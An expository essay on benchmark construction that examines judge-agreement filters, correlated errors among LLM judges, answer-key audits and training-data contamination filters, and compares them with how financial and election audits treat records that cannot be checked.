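Requiring real panels to agree can remove many items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses for 2,000 pairs. A 75% agreement threshold kept 969 pairs. The study excludes evenly split pairs when comparing filters but counts them as wrong when reporting a panel's accuracy. On a separate set of 400 pairs, the ten judges split evenly on 13%, and the majority's accuracy was 60.3%. Excluding the ties would have raised it to about 69%.

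### Sentence pairs without a consensus

Agreement filters are older than language-model judges. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For about a tenth of the pairs, four people besides the pair's author also chose a label. Any label chosen by at least three of the five became the official answer, or gold label.

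About 2% of these pairs had no such majority. Bowman and colleagues marked them with a dash instead of a label and left them out of training and evaluation, but kept them in the published files so anyone can still examine them. MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, uses the same rule. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) says that the pairs marked with a dash "should not be used in standard evaluations". *Lost in Inference* (2024), which tests language models on both collections, still excludes them.

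The loss is small because three out of five is a lenient threshold. All five labels matched for 58.3% of the pairs, so requiring unanimity would have removed nearly 42%. In one pair that passed, the first sentence describes a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, and the second describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three people labeled the pair neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. A stricter threshold would probably also have changed the balance of labels in the test, because people agreed least about neutral pairs. Agreement was 0.60 for neutral and 0.77 for contradiction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

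Some benchmark builders also require annotators to agree with a program. For *MSciNLI* (2024), a similar benchmark made from scientific texts, three experts labelled 6,992 pairs and could mark a pair as unclear. They reached no consensus on about 3%, or roughly 210 pairs. The builders dropped these and every pair where the experts' label differed from the one a program had assigned based on linking phrases, for a total of 839 pairs. In most of the dropped pairs, the experts therefore seem to have agreed with each other but not with the program, and that disagreement is weak evidence that the experts were wrong.

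### The argument for dropping contested items

The case for a fail-closed agreement filter has three steps:

1. Disagreement among the voters is a sign of a bad item.
2. Bad items add noise to the scores.
3. Dropping contested items therefore makes the scores more accurate.

The second step is mostly right, although flawed items often shift scores in one direction instead of adding random noise. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, give another reason to worry about ambiguous items, even when nobody has made a mistake. A model can learn from training data which label people usually choose. It may then match the official answers better than any individual giving an honest opinion, and so appear superhuman.

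Bowman and Dahl list three ways in which a label can be unreliable: the annotator was careless, the instructions were unclear, or reasonable people interpret the item differently. For example, people may disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say it doesn't, but some regulators have argued that it does. Collecting more labels for each item largely solves carelessness, and pilot studies largely solve unclear instructions. Neither removes legitimate disagreement, which is common. Bowman and Dahl cite an estimate that 20% of the items in several entailment collections are significantly ambiguous.

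Votes can also split because an item is hard and some voters miss the correct answer. A vote count alone does not show which of these causes is responsible, and they call for different responses. SNLI's builders discuss two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral otherwise. The builders reduced such confusion by having people write and label both sentences as descriptions of a single scene. Simply dropping the pairs that split the vote would have hidden a fault in the instructions and lost pairs that a clear convention makes usable.

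Bowman and Dahl accept discarding items with legitimate disagreement as the simplest solution. The alternatives are to give credit for any answer that trustworthy annotators support, or to ask models to predict how people's answers are distributed, but both need many more labels per item. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) argues for keeping disagreement in training data. When a larger crowd labelled some SNLI pairs, many gold labels got less than 80% of the estimated support. A majority vote among five annotators can therefore make an answer look more settled than it is.

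Disagreement among judges is a warning that the panel's label may be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models labelled 1,000 MultiNLI pairs. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the study counted the most common human label as correct. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, their majority label was right only 63.1% of the time.

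Disagreement among the judges is much weaker evidence that the item itself is bad. A unanimity filter would have dropped about 430 pairs that the majority had labelled correctly and 251 that it had labelled incorrectly, and would have kept 29 with a wrong label. If the answer key comes from a better source than the panel, such as the labels of 100 people, a split among the judges is little reason to discard the item. However, the most common human label is not always the correct one, since some of these pairs have no single right answer.

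Even if contested items were bad more often than others, the third step would not follow. The sound items among them are likely to be harder than average, so dropping them raises scores. The rise may be largest for models that resemble the judges, because the judges tend to agree on items that are easy for such models. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of all pairs, but on 90.9% of the pairs where it was unanimous.

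### Judges that make the same mistakes

Agreement among judges is persuasive when they could easily have disagreed. Nine independent judges as accurate as Kohli's would be wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs on which they all agreed, but Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of such pairs.

To measure how much independent evidence a panel provides, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics:

Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

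Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges that are as correlated as the old ones cannot raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Groups of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, though Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from the 100 collected for each item, which treats all annotators as interchangeable.

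Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of a strict threshold. Suppose that in the five-judge example the judges cast a single shared vote on 40% of the items of each kind and vote independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges is then 0.4, close to Kohli's figure. The filter admits 21.8% of flawed items under a majority rule, 13.8% when it requires four votes, and 12.1% when it requires all five, compared with 0.2% under unanimity when the judges are independent. Going from four votes to five keeps out less than another 2% of the flawed items but drops another 22% of the hard but sound items.

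More accurate judges do not necessarily help. Hossain and colleagues found that their ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 effective votes. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were together worth only 1.4. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, more often than the small models, but they tended to make the same mistakes as each other, with an error correlation of 0.56.

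The evidence on whether to choose judges from different companies is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel outperformed every individual judge, but its 21 configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the panel was either barely better than its best member or worse. Mixing strong and weak models seems a more promising way to make votes independent, but it can lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the number of independent votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. This did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy, as the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared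 with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

A low average correlation between judges' votes can also be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed 20% of the reference labels, choosing pairs where judges with a strong bias towards the first or second position already favoured the wrong response. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent. Yet only 79.1% of the pairs that passed the 75% threshold had a correct majority, compared with 90.1% when the reversed labels followed simple style cues such as length. Although the errors were artificial, they show that a benchmark builder needs some items with trusted answers to check whether a panel's agreement indicates a correct answer.

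### Wrong answers that survive an agreement check

If judges share errors, some bad items should remain in benchmarks that have already dropped the items judges disagreed on. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, using the responses of 114 models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. For each item, they fitted one curve in which very able models match the key and another in which they never do. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better, which meant that stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. Unlike the method in the study of MMLU keys, which relied on unanimous models, this one can flag an item on which models disagree.

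It flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models, judged 81% of them to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. Three groups of items had already passed some kind of agreement check:

| Group of items | Agreement that the builders required | Flagged by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | A program and a language model | 14 of 97 (14%) |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two language-model judges | 37 of 380 (10%) |
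| GPQA Diamond | Two experts who each answered correctly | 6 of 165 (4%) |

The order is weak evidence that language models share more errors than experts do, because the groups in the table also differ in subject and format, and 14 items is a small number. Errors in the answer key would explain JudgeBench's result at least as well, since two checkers can agree that a response matches the key when the key is wrong. JudgeBench's answers come from MMLU-Pro, and Land and Bikel found that errors in MMLU-Pro had passed unchanged into later benchmarks.

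The audit also depends on agreement among models. Land and Bikel left out models with nearly identical responses, but acknowledge that the remaining 114 are not fully independent. Strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer, and the method would then flag a correct key. Land and Bikel therefore recommend reviewing flagged items instead of automatically relabelling them.

Land and Bikel's study gives some support for dropping contested items. Before fitting the curves, they set aside 137 items on which the models' most common answer was tied or invalid. These were concentrated in groups of mathematics and coding items where several options were equivalent or none was clearly correct. In those groups, a tie was a good sign of a bad item, presumably because mathematics and coding questions normally have one answer that a capable model can find.

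### Keeping contested items on purpose

*JudgeSense* takes its preference items from people's votes on pairs of chatbot responses. A comparison needed at least two votes and a clear majority, and 607 comparisons failed this rule, about two-thirds of the pool if the listed removals are complete. Some of the remaining labels contradicted each other, because the same response won one comparison and lost another in a way that could not be reconciled. A program went through the list and kept an item only if it did not conflict with those already chosen. The order in which items were selected affected how contested the final set was.

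When the program processed items with the strongest majorities first, it ended with 106 items, 90.6% of which had a unanimous human vote. When it processed the most contested items first, it ended with 130, of which 75.4% were unanimous. The builders chose the second set because, as *JudgeSense* explains, competent and mediocre judges both do well on items that nearly everyone agrees about.

That reasoning is plausible, though it rests on the make-up of the two sets, not on a comparison of judges' scores on them. The choice also involved an unusually small trade-off. The percentages imply 96 unanimous items in the first set and 98 in the second, so the builders gained 22 contested items without giving up any unanimous ones. All of the contested items had already passed the majority rule.

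An earlier version used the votes less carefully. To stop judges from succeeding by always choosing the longer response, the builders removed some comparisons that the longer response had won, selecting them based on the margin of the vote. This balanced the number of comparisons won by longer and shorter responses, but not their difficulty, because 16% of one group and 54% of the other were unanimous. A judge that was good at close calls would have appeared to have a length bias.

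### Prosa's votes on grading criteria

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses votes in almost the opposite way, requiring a majority to remove an item rather than to admit it. The benchmark has 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese and grades each response against yes-or-no criteria called rubrics, which originally numbered 12,920. Three judges graded 16 models. The builders removed a rubric if at least two judges' verdicts showed that every model passed it, every model failed it, or the two best models failed it while the worst passed. A rubric stayed if only one judge's verdicts showed such a defect. Another filter removed rubrics whose verdict changed when one judge repeated its evaluation of one model.

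Together, the filters removed 4,512 rubrics (34.9%) and 19 conversations that had no rubrics left. Before filtering, the two judges that differed most gave 14 of the 16 models the same rank. Afterwards, all three judges gave identical rankings. The average gap between neighbouring models grew 47%, from 2.22 points to 3.26, which Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe as an improvement in how well the benchmark distinguishes models.

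Most or all of that increase could come from dividing by fewer rubrics. A model's score is the share of rubrics it passes. Removing a rubric that every model passes, or that every model fails, shrinks the denominator but doesn't change how many more rubrics one model passes than another. If all 4,512 removed rubrics had been of this kind, every gap between models would have grown by about 54% with no new information about the models.

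The agreement on rankings also calls for some caution. A rubric that the best models fail and the worst model passes may be badly written, but it may also record a real weakness of the best models. Because the filter uses the existing ranking to find these rubrics, it removes evidence against that ranking. The larger change came before filtering, when the judges switched from a single overall score for each response to rubrics. This raised agreement between the most divergent pair of judges from 7 of the 16 ranks to 14.

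### What judges cannot express in a forced choice

Most of these filters make each judge pick exactly one option. This keeps the counting simple, prevents judges from avoiding difficult items, and rules out ties when an odd number of judges choose between two options. With three options, ties are still possible. Kohli's panel tied on 11 of the 1,000 MultiNLI pairs, and the study broke these ties with a fixed pseudo-random rule. It also assigned pseudo-random labels to the few replies the software could not read. Random labels are harmless at that scale, but a builder who assigned them to a tenth of the items would add substantial noise to the benchmark.

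A forced choice counts a hesitant vote the same as a confident one. A judge that moves from a firm yes to a doubtful yes appears perfectly consistent, as *JudgeSense* points out, but the same shift on a five-point scale may change the rating. When *JudgeSense* reduced the five-point coherence ratings to "high" or "low", rewording lowered agreement by 7.4 percentage points instead of 18.1. High agreement on a two-way choice may therefore partly reflect how few answers the judges could give.

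*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with a method that asks raters to select every option they consider reasonable, which on an ambiguous item can mean both yes and no. If five judges all consider both answers defensible but lean towards yes, a forced choice gives a 5–0 vote, and the item passes even a unanimity filter. On another item, three judges might consider only yes defensible, while the other two accept both answers but lean towards no. The forced vote is then 3–2, which a supermajority filter would leave undecided. If the judges could select every reasonable option, all five would select yes.

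## Filters for items a model may have seen in training

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can make a score misleading even when a panel has correctly agreed that an item is clear and has the right key, because a correct answer may show only that the model has memorized the item.

A contamination filter often cannot determine whether a model saw an item in training. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually have nothing to search. Those with access may find only part of an item, such as a reading passage without its questions. A paraphrase or related document can also give away the answer without sharing any phrase with the item. OpenAI found an example in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests for one task require a parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 recalled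 that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, a detail from the published release notes.

### Text matching, step by step

The usual filter searches the training data for runs of words that also occur in the item. Here is an invented item of 20 words: "A ferry leaves the island every forty minutes. The first ferry leaves at 6:10. When does the ninth ferry leave?"

1. The program converts the text to lower case and removes the punctuation.
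2. It lists every run of n consecutive words. Real filters often use 8 to 13 words, but with n = 5 this item has 16 runs.
3. It searches the training data for each run. Suppose that a ferry company's web page says "A ferry leaves the island every forty minutes in summer." Four runs match, and together they cover the item's first eight words.
4. It calculates a contamination score, such as the share of words covered. Here that is 8 out of 20, or 40%.
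5. It compares the score with a threshold.

If a single match is enough, the item is contaminated. Some developers have instead required 70% of the runs to match, and by that rule the item is clean, because only 4 of 16 (25%) do. A builder who trusts only scores below 20% or above 80% cannot classify the item. With n = 13, none of the runs match.

The web page does not contain the problem or its answer, so the match is harmless. Suppose a homework forum also has the question "Boats depart at 40-minute intervals from 6:10. What time is the ninth?", followed by the answer, 11:30. This is a real leak, but it shares no five-word run with the item and adds nothing to the score.

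Harmless matches can also add up. If another timetable contains the words "The first ferry leaves at 6:10", the score rises to 70%, although neither timetable contains the problem. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four scoring methods on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and found that counting only the longest match generally works better than combining all matches. In the example, this keeps the score at 40%. The paper also found that a filter misses many leaks if it requires matching runs longer than eight tokens or ignores text that occurs only once in the training data.

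To compare methods without knowing which items had helped a model, they subtracted the model's score on the items a method marks as clean from its score on the full benchmark. They assumed that a larger difference means a better method. This is reasonable, but a method that happened to flag easy items would also produce a large difference.

### Which way a leaked item moves the score

Leaked items usually raise a score, while broken items can raise or lower it depending on the fault. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of leakage with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task came with a code and four possible values for a missing setting. Only a private record linked the code to the right value, so a model that had not seen the record could only guess. For each of two models, Singh trained one copy on the records for half the tasks and another copy on the records for the other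 half, so every task had a result with and without exposure.

Exposure raised accuracy from about 25% by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was nearly the same, 3.2 to 10.3 points, when the tasks were worded differently in the test. A model can therefore benefit from a leak even if the wording has changed, though the unchanged code probably made this easier. The size of the gain does not apply to ordinary benchmarks, because each record appeared 32 times in training and the models had no other way to find the answer.

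A partial leak may not help a model. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates items whose question alone had leaked from items whose answer had leaked too. On one benchmark, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 63.2% on clean items, 50.0% on items with only the question leaked, and 63.9% on items with both leaked. Seeing a question in advance is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the three groups probably differed in difficulty.

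The main risk of dropping every doubtful item is that the dropped items may be easier or harder than the rest. A strict filter removes questions about famous speeches, well-known laws and other often-quoted material. This can bias the score in either direction, whereas keeping leaked items biases it in a fairly predictable one.

### Clean subsets in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 papers

Both problems appear in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The researchers tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore searched for overlaps after training and compared GPT-3's score on the clean items with its score on the full set.

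The GPT-3 researchers chose a strict rule so that they could be confident that the items that passed were clean. On most benchmarks, a single run of 8 to 13 words that matched the training data made an item "dirty". This left some benchmarks with few clean items. In the reading test QuAC, only 38 of 7,353 items were clean, and GPT-3 scored 54.1 on those and 44.3 on the full set. In DROP, another reading test, 638 of 9,536 items were clean, and GPT-3 scored 29.5 on those and 36.5 on the full set. Contamination could explain the lower score on DROP's clean items, but every matching document for DROP contained only the source passage, not the questions or answers. The researchers thought it more likely that the clean items were a different mix from the full set.

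In a test of reversing the letters in a word, the filter flagged palindromes such as "kayak", which are trivial to reverse. This made the clean subset harder for reasons unrelated to memorization.

The filter flagged 29% of the items in PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged items were easier. They could not prove this, and published the full score with an asterisk. They published no score for several benchmarks made from Wikipedia, because almost all of their content was in the training data.

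*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models of that name, rates each item by the share of its tokens that match the training data, instead of using two categories. A matching passage may contain up to four mismatched tokens. Items below 20% are "clean" and items at 80% or above are "dirty". The paper also reports scores for items that are "not clean" and items that are "not dirty", and both groups include the items in between. It counts a benchmark as affected only if all four groups differ from the average by more than chance would explain. Apart from a small effect on MMLU as a whole, only HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, and the humanities part of MMLU met this standard.

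The published figures also allow an estimate for HellaSwag's middle band:

| Share of tokens matched | Items | Score of Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 7,391 | 80.0% |
| 20% to 80% | 1,803 | about 88% |
| 80% or more | 848 | 92.2% |
| All items | 10,042 | 82.5% |

If a builder drops the dirty items, the score is 80.0% without the middle band of doubtful items and 81.6% with it. Scores on the doubtful items are closer to those on the dirty items than to those on the clean ones, which supports dropping the doubtful items too if leaks caused the difference.

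Comparison with a smaller model, which the GPT-3 researchers used for PIQA, casts some doubt on that. On HellaSwag, the gap between dirty and clean items is 13.2 points for the 7B model and 12.2 for the 70B model, so the gap may be mostly due to the dirty items being easier, though the 70B model also had less room to improve. On the humanities questions, the gap grows from 16.1 points to 23.6, as expected if the larger model remembered more.

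*DataComp-LM* (2024) used the same 20% and 80% limits and found that the model scored about the same on the full and reduced sets of most benchmarks. On BoolQ and SQuAD, which the filter marked as highly contaminated, the model did slightly better without the dirty items. The filter was designed to catch as many leaks as possible, so it probably counted too many.

### Looking for traces in the model

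Without access to the training data, a filter has to rely on signs of a leak in the model's behaviour. One common test gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can supply the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test raises false alarms, using seven models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

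No model completed a problem exactly when given the first 60% of it. When given the first 80%, the models did so in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. A test that accepts close matches raised false alarms in 2.1% of cases at 60% and 13.1% at 80%.

On MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, the looser test at 60% flagged 22.6% of items for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For about half of these (11.4% of the benchmark), models from other families mostly could not complete the text, which suggests that Qwen had memorized it. The other half are doubtful because the endings are predictable or several families of models saw the problems in training.

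The test probably misses leaks too. Earlier research found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but a DeepSeek model built from it completed only 2.6%. The DeepSeek model may still benefit from the leak even though it can't reproduce the text, although Anand notes that this is not proven. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors and found that later training can weaken the signs of a leak, and that in one setting most did little better than guessing.

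Other detectors judge a whole dataset at once, so they cannot pick out individual items. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. One detector compares the model's confidence on the suspect data with its confidence on similar, unseen data. It raised false alarms when the two sets differed in ways other than whether the model had seen them. For all three sizes of OLMo 2, it wrongly reported that the model had trained on the practice questions of both MMLU and DROP. Another detector generates its own comparison texts, which requires more data than a typical benchmark contains.

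The third, CoDeC, has a built-in undecided band. It checks whether a model becomes less confident about an item after being shown another item from the same dataset, a sign that it may have trained on the dataset. CoDeC reports contamination if this happens on more than 80% of items and no contamination if it happens on fewer than 60%. Results in between are inconclusive. On OLMo 2, CoDeC was right in nine of 18 cases, wrong in six and inconclusive in three. Leaving out the inconclusive cases raises its accuracy only from 50% to 60%, because the six wrong results remain.

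As of late 2026, a model's long, exact completion of an item is good evidence that it saw the item in training, but failure to produce one is weak evidence that it did not. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace disclosure of the training data. Many items that pass a contamination filter are therefore better described as undecided than clean.

### One subset for all models, or one for each

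An item may have leaked to one model but not to another. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified, while a judge graded the signs of a leak from "none" to "strong". Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some tasks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, because they knew details that flawed tests required but the task descriptions left out. Verdicts can also go out of date, because no detector can guarantee that an item will stay clean (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

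If a benchmark builder drops only the items that each model saw in training, the models end up taking different tests. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones, and two equally good models would each solve 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones without any leaks, for a score of 70%. One model saw 20 of the easy items in training, and the other saw 20 of the hard ones. With those items dropped, the first model scores 65% and the second 77.5%. On the 60 items that neither model saw, both score 73.3%.

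A common subset is therefore usually better for ranking models, even though its scores may be too high or too low. But the subset shrinks quickly as models are added. If ten models had each seen a different random fifth of the items, only about 11% would be left. Adding another model would also mean recalculating all the scores. Separate subsets can also work if the builder knows which items are hard, because weighting each model's results to the original mix of easy and hard items gives both models the correct 70%.

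Anthropic took the common-subset approach to SWE-bench in its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, according to *swe bench*, a summary of that report. A model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, and if a task was flagged for any model, Anthropic dropped it for all of them. Anthropic also varied the threshold, which avoids having to pick a default for doubtful tasks. *Benchmark Contamination*, another summary, says that Mythos Preview kept its lead throughout. However, the estimate relies on similarity to the original fix, and a solution that closely matches the fix will normally pass the tests. The filter therefore removes mostly successes, which can lower a score even if the similarity is a coincidence.

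### When most of a benchmark may have leaked

Anthropic could not simply drop the leaked items from three other benchmarks. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in the training data. A strict overlap filter would therefore have discarded most of the benchmark. Anthropic instead rewrote 100 items at roughly the same difficulty. Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, so memorization probably contributed little to the results, and Anthropic published the full score.

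Many images from MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, had leaked as well, but few of its questions could be rewritten without changing their difficulty. Anthropic decided that testing only those questions would bias the results, so it left the benchmark out of the report.

On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%. To estimate how many answers it might have memorized, Anthropic ran it without web access or extended reasoning. It answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, but it sometimes did so by working through the clues at length. Counting only short responses reduced this to 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization. If the model had memorized all of those answers and also got them right in the main test, dropping those questions would lower its score to 84.6%.

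## Financial audits and election audits: an unresolved item counts as an error

In its estimate for BrowseComp, Anthropic assumed the worst about every question the model might have memorized. Financial auditors have a similar rule for records they cannot check, and statisticians have proposed one for ballots that election officials cannot find.

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious errors. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, so the auditor examines a sample and draws a conclusion about all of them. In a test of details, the auditor checks amounts, for example by comparing recorded sales with invoices. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own procedures, such as having a manager approve every payment. A payment without that approval is a deviation even if the amount is correct.

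### Records that an auditor cannot check

The international rule is in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530, which countries adopt in national versions. Under XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), the version from New Zealand's External Reporting Board, the auditor's response depends on why the planned test failed:

1. The test may not apply to the selected item. For example, an auditor looking for payment approvals might draw a cancelled cheque. Once satisfied that the company cancelled it properly, the auditor examines a replacement.
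2. Another test may do the job. If a customer ignores a letter asking it to confirm what it owes, the auditor can look for a later payment from that customer and for evidence of which invoices it settled.
3. If no suitable test is possible, perhaps because the company has lost the documents, the auditor must treat the item as a deviation in a test of controls or as a misstatement in a test of details.

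The UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), has the same requirements. The IAASB, which writes the international standards, has proposed revising three related standards but not this one (IAASB, 2026).

An auditor may replace a cheque only if there is positive evidence that it was void, and failing to find the cheque is not such evidence. A benchmark builder following the same rule could replace an item that the filter had shown to be flawed, but not one it had failed to assess.

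The US rule is slightly more flexible. It appears in *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In tests of controls, auditors should "ordinarily" count an item as a deviation if they cannot test it. In tests of details, they first consider whether counting the unexamined items as misstated would change their conclusion. If it would not, they can leave those items unexamined. If it would, they should consider other ways of getting the evidence. Auditors thus use a worst-case bound to decide whether the missing records are worth pursuing.

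### Two wrong invoices and three missing ones

Suppose that an auditor selects 60 invoices to check for a manager's approval. Two lack it, and the company cannot find another three or offer any other evidence about them. The auditor could treat the missing invoices in three ways:

| Missing invoices | Errors | Error rate | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2 of 57 | 3.5% | 6.7% |
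| Assumed correct | 2 of 60 | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Counted as errors | 5 of 60 | 8.3% | 44% |

The last column matters because a sample can look better than the population by luck. Auditors therefore set a tolerable rate in advance, the highest deviation rate they would accept, and ask how easily a population with a higher rate could have produced the sample. According to the PCAOB, a tolerable rate of 10% or more may be reasonable if the auditor has other evidence about the control, and some auditors accept a 5% to 10% risk of trusting a control too much. By those figures, an auditor would rely on the control after dropping the missing invoices or assuming they were correct, but not after counting them as errors, even though 8.3% is below 10%.

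With a tolerable error rate of 5%, a single missing invoice could change an audit's conclusion. If 5% of all the invoices were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors 4.6% of the time and at most one error 19% of the time. An auditor who found 59 correct invoices and could not find the last would have fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 5% if they dropped the missing invoice, but much weaker evidence if they counted it as an error.

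In a test of details, the auditor also scales up the errors in the sample to estimate the total error in the population. If the sample contains one in every twenty invoices, a missing $500 invoice that the auditor counts as entirely misstated adds about $10,000 to the estimate.

### Why auditors choose the harshest treatment

Dropping the three invoices assumes that they are wrong about as often as the other 57. That is doubtful, since a record may be missing because something is wrong with it. For example, an employee who made a fraudulent payment has a reason to destroy the invoice. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the reason they could not examine an item affects their assessment of fraud risk or of management's integrity.

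The company under audit also keeps the records, so a rule that dropped missing records would let it lower its apparent error rate by losing invoices. If all three missing invoices lacked approval, the true error rate in the sample would be 5 out of 60, or 8.3%, but dropping them would reduce the apparent rate to 2 out of 57, or 3.5%. When missing records count as errors, losing an unapproved invoice doesn't change the error rate and losing an approved one raises it, which gives the company a reason to keep its files in order.

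If an auditor wrongly concludes that an account is misstated, further work will ordinarily correct the mistake, so the auditor mainly loses time. If the auditor wrongly accepts a misstated account, the error may end up in the published accounts, which is why XRB describes wrong acceptance as the auditor's primary concern. Counting missing records as errors makes wrong acceptance less likely but creates more unnecessary work.

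### Ballots that officials cannot find

To check a machine's count, election officials can run a risk-limiting audit, in which they examine randomly selected paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never find it, they count all the ballots by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result if the two differ. The risk limit is the largest chance that this procedure leaves a wrong result uncorrected, so with a 5% limit, officials have at least a 95% chance of correcting one. Stark (2020) adds in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* that the procedure never changes a correct result. Both guarantees require a trustworthy set of paper ballots.

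Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2023) found that no jurisdiction required this kind of audit for every contest. Georgia required an audit of one contest every two years, and Colorado required audits of two contests in each election.

To select ballots at random, officials need a ballot manifest, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each. Manifests sometimes contain mistakes, for instance when a few ballots from one precinct end up among another's. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) gives an example in which officials randomly select the 142nd ballot in the 89th container, but the container holds only 140. If they drew another ballot instead, they would be dropping the missing one.

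Bañuelos and Stark instead have officials pretend to have found whichever ballot would most weaken the evidence for the reported winner. They call this imaginary ballot an "evil zombie". In a ballot-polling audit, officials only tally the votes on the selected ballots, and the imaginary ballot counts as a vote for every losing candidate at once. In a comparison audit, they check each paper ballot against the machine's record of it. The worst discrepancy is a vote for a loser that the machine recorded for the winner. Correcting it shrinks the margin by two, because the winner loses a vote and the loser gains one.

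The argument that this preserves the risk limit is easiest to follow when the manifest has the right total but puts some ballots in the wrong containers:

1. With a perfect manifest, officials are equally likely to draw any ballot, and the audit leaves a wrong result in place at most 5% of the time.
2. With misplaced ballots, the manifest lists some places that are empty, and the same number of real ballots have no place on the list. Officials could never draw those ballots.
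3. Imagine assigning each unlisted ballot to one of the empty places. Officials are then equally likely to draw any real ballot, as the statistical test requires.
4. When they draw an empty place, they do not know how that voter voted. They score it as the worst possible ballot, so the evidence for the winner is never stronger than it would have been with the real ballot in front of them.
5. A wrong result is therefore no more likely to survive than it would be with a perfect manifest.

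The last step depends on the hand count. *Assertion-Based Approaches* states the principle in general form: anything that makes a full hand count more likely cannot increase the risk. (*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) is a guide to extending these audits to other voting systems.)

The method also works if the manifest is too short. If voters cast 23,000 ballots and the manifest lists 22,371, officials draw numbers from 1 to 23,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a missing ballot. Bañuelos and Stark found, to their surprise, that it is enough to assume the worst about the missing ballots officials draw, without reducing the margin as if all 629 unlisted ballots were votes for the loser.

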